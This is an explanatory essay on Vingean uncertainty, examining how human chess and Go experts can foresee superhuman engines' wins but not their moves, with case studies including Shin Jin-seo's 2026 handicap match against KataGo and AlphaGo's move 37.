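# Human experts facing superhuman game engines as a case of Vingean uncertainty

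## What is Vingean uncertainty, and why are game engines the standard example?

Vingean uncertainty is the state of someone who cannot predict what a more capable agent will do next but can predict, with good reason, that the agent will succeed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea, which is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. The usual illustration is a game of chess against a computer. A club player has little idea which piece the program will move but no doubt that it will win. Software that plays a board game and rates positions is called an engine. The best chess and Go engines are superhuman, meaning that they nearly always beat the strongest human players in normal play. Professionals in both games have studied and prepared with engines of that strength for years, so the idea can be tested against a long record.

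### The argument from Deep Blue

Deep Blue was the IBM chess engine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site that covered mathematics and AI alignment, bases its whole argument on Deep Blue. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could play those moves yourself and be as strong as Deep Blue. Its programmers were nowhere near that strong, so they could not have predicted its every move.

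The programmers had to give up knowing what moves their program would make in order to build a player stronger than themselves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), consider the alternative, in which the programmers write down in advance the move they think best for every position. There are far too many positions for that, but even with unlimited time, the resulting program would have played no better than the programmers, who could not have beaten Kasparov.

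The programmers still knew where Deep Blue's moves would lead. They had written the procedure it used to compare moves, and they knew that it favored moves leading towards won positions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this a "non-local criterion of optimality". The programmers could be confident about the kind of position the moves would lead to without knowing, say, how the engine would answer a particular attack on its king.

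The argument is sound, I think most readers will agree, but it is easy to take more from it than it gives.

The argument rules out predicting every move exactly. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) recasts it as a proof by contradiction about superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, but the system is by definition smarter than any person. He adds that statistical prediction can still be better than chance. That is a large concession for chess, where someone might predict nine in ten of an engine's moves and still lose every game because of the moves they missed.

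An engine can also steer towards a win and still lose. In 1996 the programmers had the same grounds for believing that Deep Blue would steer towards won positions, but Kasparov beat it 4–2, as a reader's comment under Arbital's *Deep Blue* points out. People who know the search procedure can predict what the engine will aim for, but they learn from results how well it does against a given opponent.

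Another reader, commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, asked whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is possible in principle. Alan Turing wrote a chess program in 1951 and executed it by hand, according to Grosse and Ba in *CSC421/2516 Lecture 22*, a set of university slides. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of that, and over a thousand years for a three-minute move. The article allows for this by saying that the programmers lose their ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". A professional who owns a copy of an engine can always find out its move by running it, but Vingean uncertainty concerns the ability to foresee the move unaided, which the professional lacks.

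### From an unwritten story to Vinge's principle

Vinge encountered the problem when, after his story "Bookworm, Run!", he tried to write something like a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Law* quotes Vinge's account along with Yudkowsky's rule that fictional characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. This makes the character faster than the author, but it doesn't help with the harder task of writing a character who thinks better.

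In his 1993 essay "Technological Singularity", Vinge described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future", where even their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable. Yudkowsky agreed that a smarter mind's actions are unpredictable, but argued that their results can be predicted. He developed this idea mainly in two blog posts from October 2008. "Expected Creative Surprises" contains a line, quoted by Yampolskiy, about the "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". "Belief in Intelligence" followed a day later. The Arbital article on Vingean uncertainty explicitly presents the idea as a rejection of the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

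Vinge's principle is the narrower claim that whoever designs an agent more capable than themselves will not know its exact actions in advance. Arbital derives it from the Deep Blue argument and applies it to any agent that builds another or rewrites its own code. Such an agent has to approve the new design without knowing what the new agent will do. In a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares write that a self-improving system must therefore reason about its smarter successors in abstract terms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a plainer version, in which an agent has to trust its future self to apply its intelligence to the same goals, without being able to say how it will do so.

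Vinge's principle and Vingean uncertainty can each apply without the other. The principle is only a claim about what can't be known, so a person could accept it and still think, as Vinge did in 1993, that nothing useful can be known about the results either. Vingean uncertainty adds confidence in the outcome. It also applies to people who have designed nothing, such as a grandmaster looking at an engine's moves on a screen.

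Later writers often add that uncertainty about an agent's actions grows as the agent gets stronger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this claim, and Yampolskiy offers the rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence. The Deep Blue argument shows only that a weaker player's predictions must fail somewhere, not that they fail more often against a stronger engine. The opposite could be true in some positions, where a very strong player reliably finds the one good move, which an expert can also see, while a beginner might play anything. Settling the question requires counting how often predictions fail against players of different strengths.

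### The same forecast for two opponents

We can separate the two halves of Vingean uncertainty with a small calculation. Suppose you narrow your opponent's next move down to five options and give each a probability of 20%. The standard measure of this uncertainty is entropy, the average amount of surprise to expect. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Five equally likely options have an entropy of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

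You could make that same forecast for two opponents. The first picks among the five moves at random and beats you half the time, so, leaving draws aside, your uncertainty about the result is 1 bit. The second is a top engine that beats you 99% of the time, so your uncertainty about the result is −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits. You are equally unsure of both opponents' next moves, but more than twelve times as unsure of the result against the random one.

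The 20% means something different for each opponent. Suppose one of the five moves is best and you can't tell which. The random opponent plays it one time in five, because it chooses without regard to quality. The engine plays it nearly every time, and your 20% reflects only your ignorance of which move it is. Over forty moves, the random opponent's chance of playing the best one every time is about 1 in 10²⁸.

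Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player named RandomBlue, which draws each move from the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's moves. You therefore predict their moves equally well, but you still expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. The article attributes this to a lack of logical omniscience, meaning that nobody can work out everything that follows from what they already know. Chess players can see the whole position, so a player with unlimited time to calculate would know the best move and would not need to assign probabilities.

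A surprising move also means opposite things depending on which opponent played it. Suppose you expected move *x* and Deep Blue played *z*, to which you had given a low probability. Deep Blue plays the move it estimates has the highest expected value, so it must have rated *z* above *x* and every other move. The most likely explanation is that *z* is better than you thought, and you should expect the rest of the game to go worse for you. If RandomBlue plays *z*, it has probably drawn a bad move, and your prospects have improved. The inference about Deep Blue depends on its estimates being better than yours in that position. If they are worse, your low opinion of *z* may have been right.

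Entropy and surprise don't by themselves measure how good a move is. An article on Lichess, a free chess site, applies both measures to openings and describes a position in which players had chosen the same pawn move in 430 of 462 games. Teimour Radjabov, a grandmaster, played a bishop move instead. Based on those figures, his move had at least 3.85 bits of surprise, compared with 0.1 for the usual move. He lost the game, but his troubles began later, so the surprise would have been a poor guide to whether the move was a mistake.

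### Why games make a good test

*Belief in Intelligence* examines what it means for a weak chess player to believe that Kasparov is strong. Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is a weak player himself, so he would predict the same moves for both. His belief that Kasparov is better must therefore appear in his prediction of the result, as a higher probability that Kasparov wins. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a strange city, when he can't predict any of the turns but is sure of the destination.

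Readers of the post were unimpressed, and one made a good objection. A thermostat will hold a room at 20°C, this commenter wrote, but nobody can say when it will turn the heating on, because that depends on the weather and on who is in the room. Control systems ordinarily produce predictable results through unpredictable actions. Another commenter gave the example of a pinball machine, where the ball takes an unpredictable path but still ends up in the hole.

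The pinball objection is the easier of the two, and a reply under the post answers it. Anyone who knows the odds at each bumper can work out that the ball will reach the bottom, but the odds of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to show that he will win, as the RandomBlue example shows. The thermostat objection mostly succeeds, because there is nothing mysterious about an agent that adjusts its actions to reach a fixed result. But the thermostat's rule is trivial, and the observer lacks information about the weather. Likewise, the observer in the car lacks the friend's knowledge of the streets. In chess and Go, both sides see the whole position, and the observer lacks only the ability to calculate and judge well enough. That makes a board game a purer case of facing greater skill than either the car or the thermostat.

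Games have practical advantages too. The rules define success, so the purpose of the engine's moves is clear. A game ends within hours, and anyone can repeat the experiment thousands of times. The strength of human experts is also known fairly precisely.

The game has to be hard enough because, as Arbital notes, the unpredictability can disappear in a very simple, closed domain, where people may already know the best play. Noughts and crosses is an example. Chess and Go are far more complex. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives typical figures of 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and 250 and 150 for Go. These figures imply more than 10¹²³ possible sequences of moves in chess and more than 10³⁵⁹ in Go.

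### How engines choose their moves

Chess is played on a board of 64 squares, and each side has sixteen pieces of six kinds that move differently. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent cannot stop, and many games between strong players end in draws. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, after White receives a few points for moving second.

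Engines for both games rely on tree search, which means looking ahead through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. No computer can search the whole tree, so an engine has to cut it down. It can stop at some depth and assign the position a number for how good it is instead of searching further, and it can spend little or no time on moves that seem unpromising.

Deep Blue and the older versions of Stockfish, a free chess engine, did this with rules that people had written. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the Stockfish of 2016. Its evaluation was a weighted sum of features such as piece values, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Its search used alpha-beta pruning. Once the engine finds a reply good enough to refute a move, it skips all the other replies to that move, which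 saves a great deal of work without changing the answer. Stockfish also used riskier shortcuts, and searched about 70 million positions a second.

This approach worked poorly for Go, largely because nobody could write down a good evaluation. DeepMind's AlphaGo used two neural networks. A policy network gives each legal move a probability of being played, and a value network estimates who will win from a position. DeepMind trained the first policy network on 30 million positions from human games on an online server, until it picked the human expert's move 57% of the time. The team then improved a copy through self-play, in which the program plays against versions of itself and is trained to make the winning side's moves more likely. The value network learned from 30 million further positions, each from a different self-play game.

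AlphaGo's search joined the two networks. It ran many simulated lines of play from the current position, and at each step followed the move *a* with the highest total of

Q(*a*) + u(*a*), where u(*a*) is proportional to P(*a*) / (1 + N(*a*)).

Q is the average evaluation of the lines searched through the move so far, P is the probability the policy network gives the move, and N is the number of visits to the move so far. Early on, the search mostly follows the policy network. As visits accumulate, the second term shrinks and the choice depends mainly on the evaluations. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits. It evaluated the last position of each line by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played from that position to the end. The policy network that imitated humans worked better in this search than the stronger copy trained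 further by self-play. Silver and colleagues suppose that this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's engine of 2017, dropped the human games and the quick playouts. It began with random play and the rules, and a single network supplied both the move probabilities **p** and the value *v*. Training reduced the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

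The first term pulls the value towards the result *z* of the self-play game. The second pulls the move probabilities towards **π**, the distribution produced by the search, and the third keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large. The search improves on the network's raw probabilities, and the network learns to match the search, so the next search starts from better probabilities. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the 2016 Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew 72 while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

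Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they could read its evaluation function and see why it preferred a safe king. AlphaZero's makers knew its goal, search procedure and training method, but they hadn't written its moves or the reasons for choosing them.

The engines that players now use at home descend from both lines. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions and kept the fast alpha-beta search. They later removed the handwritten formula. KataGo, a free Go engine that David Wu released in 2019, is built on AlphaZero's method with additions specific to Go. It also predicts the final score, so it can estimate a player's lead in points as well as the chance of winning.

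| Engine | Game | Where its judgment comes from | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Go | human games, then self-play | guided by policy and value networks, plus quick playouts |
| AlphaZero (2017) | chess, shogi, Go | self-play from the rules alone | guided by one network with both outputs |
| Stockfish (since 2020) | chess | small neural network for evaluation | alpha-beta, many millions of positions a second |
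| KataGo (since 2019) | Go | self-play, with Go-specific additions | guided by one network, which also predicts the score |

### When machines passed the best humans

Programs overtook the best human players over about a decade in chess and in less than two years in Go. Kasparov beat Deep Blue in February 1996 but lost the rematch in May 1997, and in 2006 the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, a commercial program. In Go, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, the first time a program had defeated a professional at the full-sized game. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, 4–1. *Can artificial intelligence be ethical?* (World Economic Forum, 2016) compared that result with Deep Blue's victory twenty years earlier. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

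The gap in chess has kept growing. TechSpot, a technology news site, puts Stockfish's Elo rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever. Elo ratings measure skill, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A gap of 800 points corresponds to an expected score of 99% for the higher-rated player. The comparison with Carlsen is rough, though, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

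## How much can an expert predict about a stronger player?

We can measure both halves of Vingean uncertainty. Ratings and handicap games show how far people can trust a forecast that the stronger side will win. To measure how predictable its moves are, we can compare experts' moves with those an engine would have played in the same positions.

### What a rating gap predicts

The Elo system turns a difference in rating into a forecast. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

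E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A gap of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 0.99. The formula is easier to picture as odds. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so the favorite is 10 to 1 at 400 points, 100 to 1 at 800 and 1,000 to 1 at 1,200.

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the chance of winning. A chess player who scores 0.91 might win 91 games in a hundred and lose nine, or win 82 and draw 18. AlphaZero's 28 wins and 72 draws against the 2016 Stockfish give a score of 0.64, which the formula converts to a gap of only about 100 points, even though Stockfish never won a game. In chess, an observer can be much surer that the stronger side won't lose than that it will win.

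*Chess and Informatics* (Regan, 2017) recounts that the physicist Arpad Elo devised the system in the United States in the 1950s and that the World Chess Federation adopted it from 1971. It rates people relative to other people. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change any forecast about a game between engines. A human rating list and an engine rating list can therefore both be accurate and still have no fixed relation to each other. Only games between people and engines could establish that relation, and strong players have little reason to play serious games without a handicap when they expect to lose.

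Playing games without a handicap would also be a slow way to measure the gap. A human rated 800 Elo points below the engine would expect to score about one point in a hundred games, and one rated 1,200 below about one in a thousand. A hundred-game match could easily end 100–0 in either case.

Rating gaps in Go can produce implausible predictions about games between people and engines. In *Article*, on a chess-programming forum, de Groot cited a provisional rating of 14,156.4 for KataGo's latest network. The highest rating any human Go player has reached is 3,697, according to Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*. Taken literally, the difference means that the best human would score about one point in 10²⁶ games. But KataGo's rating comes from games among its own networks, and the formula multiplies the odds along the chain. If A is a 10 to 1 favorite over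 B, and B is a 10 to 1 favorite over C, the formula makes A a 100 to 1 favorite over C. Small errors in that assumption compound over a long series of networks, and a network's skill at beating a near-copy of itself may not carry over to beating a person.

None of this matters much for predicting that the engine will win. On paper, Stockfish leads Magnus Carlsen by nearly 800 points. If the true gap is 600, the engine's expected score is 0.97, and if it is 1,000, the expected score is 0.997.

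People have even forecast the strength of engines that did not exist yet. Regan quotes a 1990 article by Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought. They expected a machine examining a billion positions a second to look 14 or 15 single moves ahead and reach a rating of about 3400. They did not predict any of its moves, and wrote that a computer "reaches the same ends by different means" from a human player. This is a clear example of Vingean prediction, although speed turned out to be a crude guide to strength. Deep Blue ran at a fifth of that speed in 1997, and its 3.5–2.5 win over Kasparov corresponds to a rating lead of only 58 points, estimated from just six games. Twenty years later, AlphaZero was far stronger at a much lower speed because it was much better at choosing which positions to examine.

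### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Handicap games avoid the problem of the two scales because they measure the person against the engine directly. The organizers give the weaker side a head start and see whether the games become close. If they do, each result is informative.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, placing two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. He told 김 (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, an interview for the newspaper Busan Ilbo, that he chose the handicap himself. He had thought that even two stones would be hard, and described the engine as a kind of wall.

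Estimates of the two stones' value range from about 17 to about 19 points. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) gives about 17, and the Shanghai news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) gives 18.5. A commenter on Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) estimates about 19.

The time limits also favored Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, and the organizers stopped it from calculating while Shin was thinking. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to the ZDNet Korea report *신진서, 최강 바둑 AI '카타고'에 2연승…역전 우승* (김, 2026). These are consumer cards from 2020, far less powerful than the specialized machines behind AlphaGo. The second game lasted about 4 hours 50 minutes. KataGo can have used at most about 50 minutes of that, so Shin must have thought for around four hours.

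| Date | Result | Moves | How the game went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 | early fighting, which KataGo won |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 | a long prepared opening, then defense |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | both sides built territory, with little fighting |

Shin resigned the first game (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, in the newspaper Segye Ilbo). He lost largely because of an early move he had not expected (천, 2026, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*). Live in the Future describes the exchange as an early counterattack by Shin, which KataGo answered with what Shin later called a "lethal counter-strike".

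Shin blamed his losses on simply copying AI moves, which he said had led to heavy fighting and "frequent, easy losses". He lost only one official game, so "frequent" presumably includes practice games. Live in the Future also writes that he went back to instinct in that first game, which sounds like the opposite of copying. Both may be true, since Shin has studied with KataGo for six years and many of his instincts probably now come from the engine.

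The newspaper column *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (정, 2026) reports that Shin worked on his plan for the second game for more than a month. He opened with a variation of the "flying knife", a corner sequence that professionals regard as fair to both sides. Some of its lines run for dozens of moves and fill a large part of the board. An even exchange helps the player who is already ahead, because the lead stays the same while the opponent has less space to catch up. Both sides' good moves in the flying knife are also largely forced, so Shin could work out KataGo's replies before the game.

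The plan held until the middle of the game, when KataGo counterattacked. Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. He found the right reply, played the endgame precisely and won by 4.5 points. This made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though he received a two-stone handicap (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*).

In the third game KataGo played a different first move, but Shin kept to the same approach. He avoided complicated fights, attacked on move 80 and turned a large area along the top and in the center into territory. He told Busan Ilbo that he had been sure of winning before move 100, because he did not expect the territories to change much after that. An expert can evidently also predict his own win against a stronger player, if the head start is big enough and the position has settled.

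### What the match measured

According to ZDNet Korea, many people in the Go world had expected less of Shin and thought a single win would be an achievement. KataGo had been overwhelming professionals at two stones, which was the reason for their doubts according to the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, as cited by 观察者网. Shin himself had hoped to win all three games, but after losing the first he thought even one win would be hard.

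So the result, supposedly the easy part to predict under Vingean uncertainty, became hard to predict once the handicap made the games close. If each side has an even chance of winning, the result carries a full bit of uncertainty. KataGo was no weaker than before, and its moves were no easier to predict. The usual confidence that an engine will win depends on its advantage under the conditions of play, as well as on its skill.

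The display next to the board gave Shin an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game. His estimate had also reached 99% at some point in each of the first two games, one of which he lost. The estimate is roughly the chance of winning if two players of KataGo's strength continued from that position, whereas professionals who expected Shin to lose from there were predicting the result with Shin himself playing.

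Three games give only a rough estimate of Shin's chances against KataGo. If his chance in each game were one in four, he would win at least two of the three about 16% of the time. If it were one in ten, he would do so about 3% of the time. Two stones looks close to the right handicap for Shin, but KataGo could still be the favorite with that handicap, and its record against other professionals suggests that it might be.

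Live in the Future estimates the gap in skill by subtracting Shin's winning margins from his head start. It gets more than 18 points in the first game, 13.5 in the second and about 7 in the third, and concludes that the gap depends on the style of play. I don't think the margins can support that conclusion. The first game ended in resignation, so it has no margin. A leader in Go also gives up points to make the win safer, so a final score can understate how well the leader played. The article does say that its figures are "directional, not precise" and that a proper test would need about thirty games.

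The idea behind the calculation is more plausible than the numbers. A weaker player who is ahead wants fewer complications, since each one gives the stronger player a chance to gain. Shin's plan reduced complications, and so did KataGo's way of playing. He told reporters that KataGo's perfection was a weakness, because it does not take bold gambles when it is behind. This is because KataGo judges a move by the best replies it can find, so it rates a trap as a bad move if a perfect opponent would avoid it, even if a tired human would probably fall into it. KataGo played Shin largely as though it were playing itself. An engine built to exploit human mistakes could perhaps give him more than two stones.

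羊城晚报 describes another disadvantage for the human side. If an engine starts a fight or leaves one of its weak groups undefended, its opponent is almost certain that the engine has already worked out the answer. A human who did the same might be bluffing or have missed something, so a professional would look for a way to punish the move. Against an engine, the professional tends to back off. The professional is making the same inference that Deep Blue's surprising moves prompted, but with a clock running. The inference is usually correct, but it also protects the engine when the engine has made a mistake. Shin avoided fights altogether, so he had to make that judgment less often.

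### What the headlines left out

The Korean newspaper 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) announced a "human triumph" over the AI god of Go. In September, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* brought the story to a wider audience. Neither headline mentions the two-stone handicap. CobraCommander quoted an article's sentence about the handicap in an online discussion, where another reader wrote that the headline had led them to assume the games were played without one.

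The omission matters because it reverses the finding. A win without a handicap would have meant that the engine was no longer superhuman, whereas a win with two stones shows roughly how large a head start the best human needs. Shin told Busan Ilbo that he did not think he had beaten AI, and that games without a handicap were still too difficult because people could barely hold out while playing their best. He saw his achievement as the conviction that he could narrow the gap. He would like to try again with a less favorable handicap, he said in 이데일리's *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026).

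PC Gamer's opening sentence also wrongly calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, on 21 July. He had already won on 19 July, and amateurs had earlier beaten Go engines without a handicap by exploiting a fault in them. ZDNet Korea mentions the two stones but adds that KataGo received 18.5 points in compensation, which would have roughly cancelled Shin's head start. The figure matches other reports' estimate of his lead, so the reporter most likely assigned it to the wrong side.

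Even with those corrections, the match is unusual. Professionals often play engines, but mostly in casual games at about a minute a move. According to Lantz, in *go lives*, nobody had treated such games as a serious match or offered much prize money before Shin played KataGo. Shin received 250 million won and a car, and had good reason to try his hardest.

### Giving odds in chess

Chess players measure the same thing with odds games, in which the stronger side starts without a pawn, a knight or more. Live in the Future compares Shin's head start to giving a grandmaster a rook, but this comparison is a guess. A lead in Go already counts toward the final score, whereas a chess player must still turn an extra piece into checkmate and can lose the advantage through a single oversight.

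Leela Chess Zero, a free program built on AlphaZero's method, is the engine best known for giving odds. Its developers trained separate networks for games that it starts a piece down. By 2025, one of these networks was beating grandmasters in fast online games despite starting without a knight, a disadvantage that normally decides a game between two grandmasters.

An ordinary engine is badly suited to these games, for the reason Shin noticed in KataGo. Its search assumes that the opponent will find the best replies, and when the engine starts a knight down, every move loses against those replies. It may then choose the move that loses most slowly, which can mean exchanging pieces until the position is simple enough for any grandmaster to win. Training a network for odds play favors complicated positions, because opponents make more mistakes in them and the network is rewarded for those mistakes.

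Confidence that Leela will win from a knight down has a different basis. It rests partly on expecting the human to make mistakes, since Leela has no chance without them. It also depends heavily on the time limit, because a grandmaster with hours to think makes fewer mistakes than one with three minutes. We therefore can't infer from fast games what odds Leela could give in a match as slow as Shin's.

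### How often experts find the engine's move

The most widely quoted figures on moves are again about Shin, who plays KataGo's first choice 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals. Live in the Future attributes both numbers to a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (*baduk* is Korean for Go), which it cites through MIT Technology Review. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* also reports that Shin matches AI's choices more than 37% of the time.

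Someone choosing at random among the 250 or so legal moves would match KataGo's preferred move about 0.4% of the time. Shin's 37.5% is more than ninety times that rate. He still plays a different move most of the time, even though he is the best player in the world and starts his mornings by studying KataGo's preferred moves.

An agreement rate like this one measures prediction only indirectly. Obvious replies that any professional would find, such as saving a group from capture, push the rate up, while counting every different move as a miss, even one almost as good as the engine's, pushes it down. The engine's first choice can also change with the network version and the length of the search, so the 2022 figure may not hold for the KataGo that Shin faced in 2026.

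More importantly, Shin was trying to win those games, not to predict KataGo's moves. If asked to predict them, he could name the move he would play himself and be right 37.5% of the time in positions like these. He could probably do better, because he knows some moves KataGo tends to play that he would not dare to play himself. The agreement rate is therefore best read as a lower bound on how well he can predict KataGo's moves.

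The previous section left open whether predictions fail more often as the gap in strength grows. The Korean figures fit that idea, since the strongest human agrees with the engine most. But they compare different people with one engine, and a proper test would compare one person's predictions about engines of different strengths. Shin also copies KataGo, which raises his rate of agreement regardless of his strength. Human play in general has also become more like the engines' play, and Scientific American reports that its quality rose after AlphaGo's matches of 2016 and 2017.

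Shin and another professional, Kim, don't understand all of AI's moves, according to MIT Technology Review, which towforce (2026) quotes in *Article* on the same chess-programming forum. Kim said that AI seemed to be "thinking in a higher dimension".

### Why partial prediction is not enough

Suppose an expert could predict 60% of an engine's moves, well above Shin's agreement rate. This would still be consistent with Vinge's principle, which concerns the whole course of action. If each prediction independently had a 0.6 probability of being right, the chance of predicting forty moves in a row would be 0.6⁴⁰, or about 1 in 750 million.

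| Chance of predicting each move | Chance of predicting 40 in a row |
|---|---|
| 37.5% | about 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| 60% | about 1 in 750 million |
| 90% | about 1 in 70 |
| 98.3% | about 1 in 2 |

An expert would need to be right 98.3% of the time just to have an even chance of calling all forty.

Real games are less uniform than this, because some moves are nearly forced and others are wide open. For the same average, that makes a perfect run even less likely. If twenty of the moves are 90% predictable and the other twenty only 30%, the average is still 60%, but the chance of predicting all forty falls to about 1 in 240 billion, mostly because of the twenty hard moves.

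Shin took advantage of the same unevenness in the second game by choosing an opening in which KataGo had few good moves, all well known, and preparing for them. This left him very little Vingean uncertainty about a large part of the board. He still could not predict KataGo in general, and the uncertainty returned in the middle game, when he thought he might be losing.

The engine's advantage comes entirely from the moves that the expert would not have played. In Shin's first game, each side made about 122 moves. At an agreement rate of 37.5%, he would have departed from KataGo's first choice about 76 times, and an average loss of a quarter of a point each time would have erased his 18.5-point head start. None of those moves need have looked like a mistake. A large error can also erase a lead at once, as the early move that Shin had not expected may have done.

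## Which engine moves did experts call wrong and later accept?

The best-known example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, played in Seoul on 10 March 2016. Professionals first took it for a mistake, but within hours some were calling it beautiful. Go players later accepted an opening move that teachers used to forbid, and chess grandmasters had to make sense of the sacrifices AlphaZero played against Stockfish. The evidence that the engine was right is much stronger in some of these cases than in others.

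### The position and the move

AlphaGo, playing black, had already made some odd moves. In *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, a blog post from the same day, Kierulf (2016) points to move 13, which AlphaGo played at the top although professionals would first have extended along the bottom. Move 15 was a "peep", a threat to cut two enemy stones apart, which players usually save for much later.

With move 36, Lee claimed territory on the right side with a stone on the fourth line from the edge. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a draft blog post on Kenneth Regan's university site, gives the point as Q11. Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank commentating in English, thought a "more normal move" for Black would be P7, which supports the black stones in the lower right. AlphaGo played P10, on the fifth line and diagonally next to Lee's stone.

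Players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the enemy stone down towards the edge, and the two sides then tend to build parallel walls, one facing the edge and the other facing the center. A shoulder hit normally lands on the fourth line, against a stone on the third. Some arithmetic shows why the extra line matters. Imagine that the two walls ran all the way around the board:

| Edge player's wall | Points enclosed at the edge | Center player's wall | Points enclosed in the center |
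|---|---|---|---|
| third line | 136 | fourth line | 121 |
| fourth line | 192 | fifth line | 81 |

The usual shoulder hit gives a nearly even trade, but one line further in, the edge player gets more than twice as much as the center player. The table assumes walls around the whole board, which nobody builds, but it gives a fair idea of the trade-off players learn. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* says the move seemed to give White territory, although a shoulder hit is usually meant to limit it. The *Stonefight* post says its writer first took it for a beginner's move.

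High moves of this kind had a precedent. One contributor to the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* recalled that the Japanese professional Takemiya had played even higher, on the sixth line, and let opponents take territory on the fourth. But Takemiya did so when he was building a huge center, which AlphaGo did not have on move 37.

### What Redmond, Fan Hui and Lee did

Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, because he assumed someone had relayed the move wrongly. His co-commentator also thought it was a mistake. Another player in the forum thread had read that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves and rated it the work of a middling professional. That player wasn't sure it was this move, so the story is weak evidence.

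Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, said of Move 37, "It's not a human move." He also kept calling it beautiful, according to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a report from the match. Fan was advising DeepMind and had spent months playing against the program, so he knew its style better than any other professional but was not a neutral judge.

Lee left the room with his clock running and took about 15 of his remaining 95 minutes to reply. The obvious answer was Q10, which would have secured the right side, but he played P11 because he felt he had to defend the area above. He lost after 211 moves. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) reports that he said at the press conference that he was "quite speechless" and had never felt he was leading. He later said that he had considered AlphaGo merely a machine for calculating probabilities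 until he saw this move, and that AlphaGo was surely creative.

Redmond had also accepted the move by the next day. He told the American Go E-Journal that it had surprised him, and he called the whole game "exquisite".

### What the stone did later

Kierulf gives the most specific explanation. The shoulder hit made sense of the early peep and of a stone AlphaGo had added on move 29, and Black ended up with about 10 points of territory there. Go Magic adds that the shoulder hit linked distant parts of the board and supported several weak groups at once. On the right side, Lee eventually had to defend two lines closer to the edge than if he had secured it with Q10.

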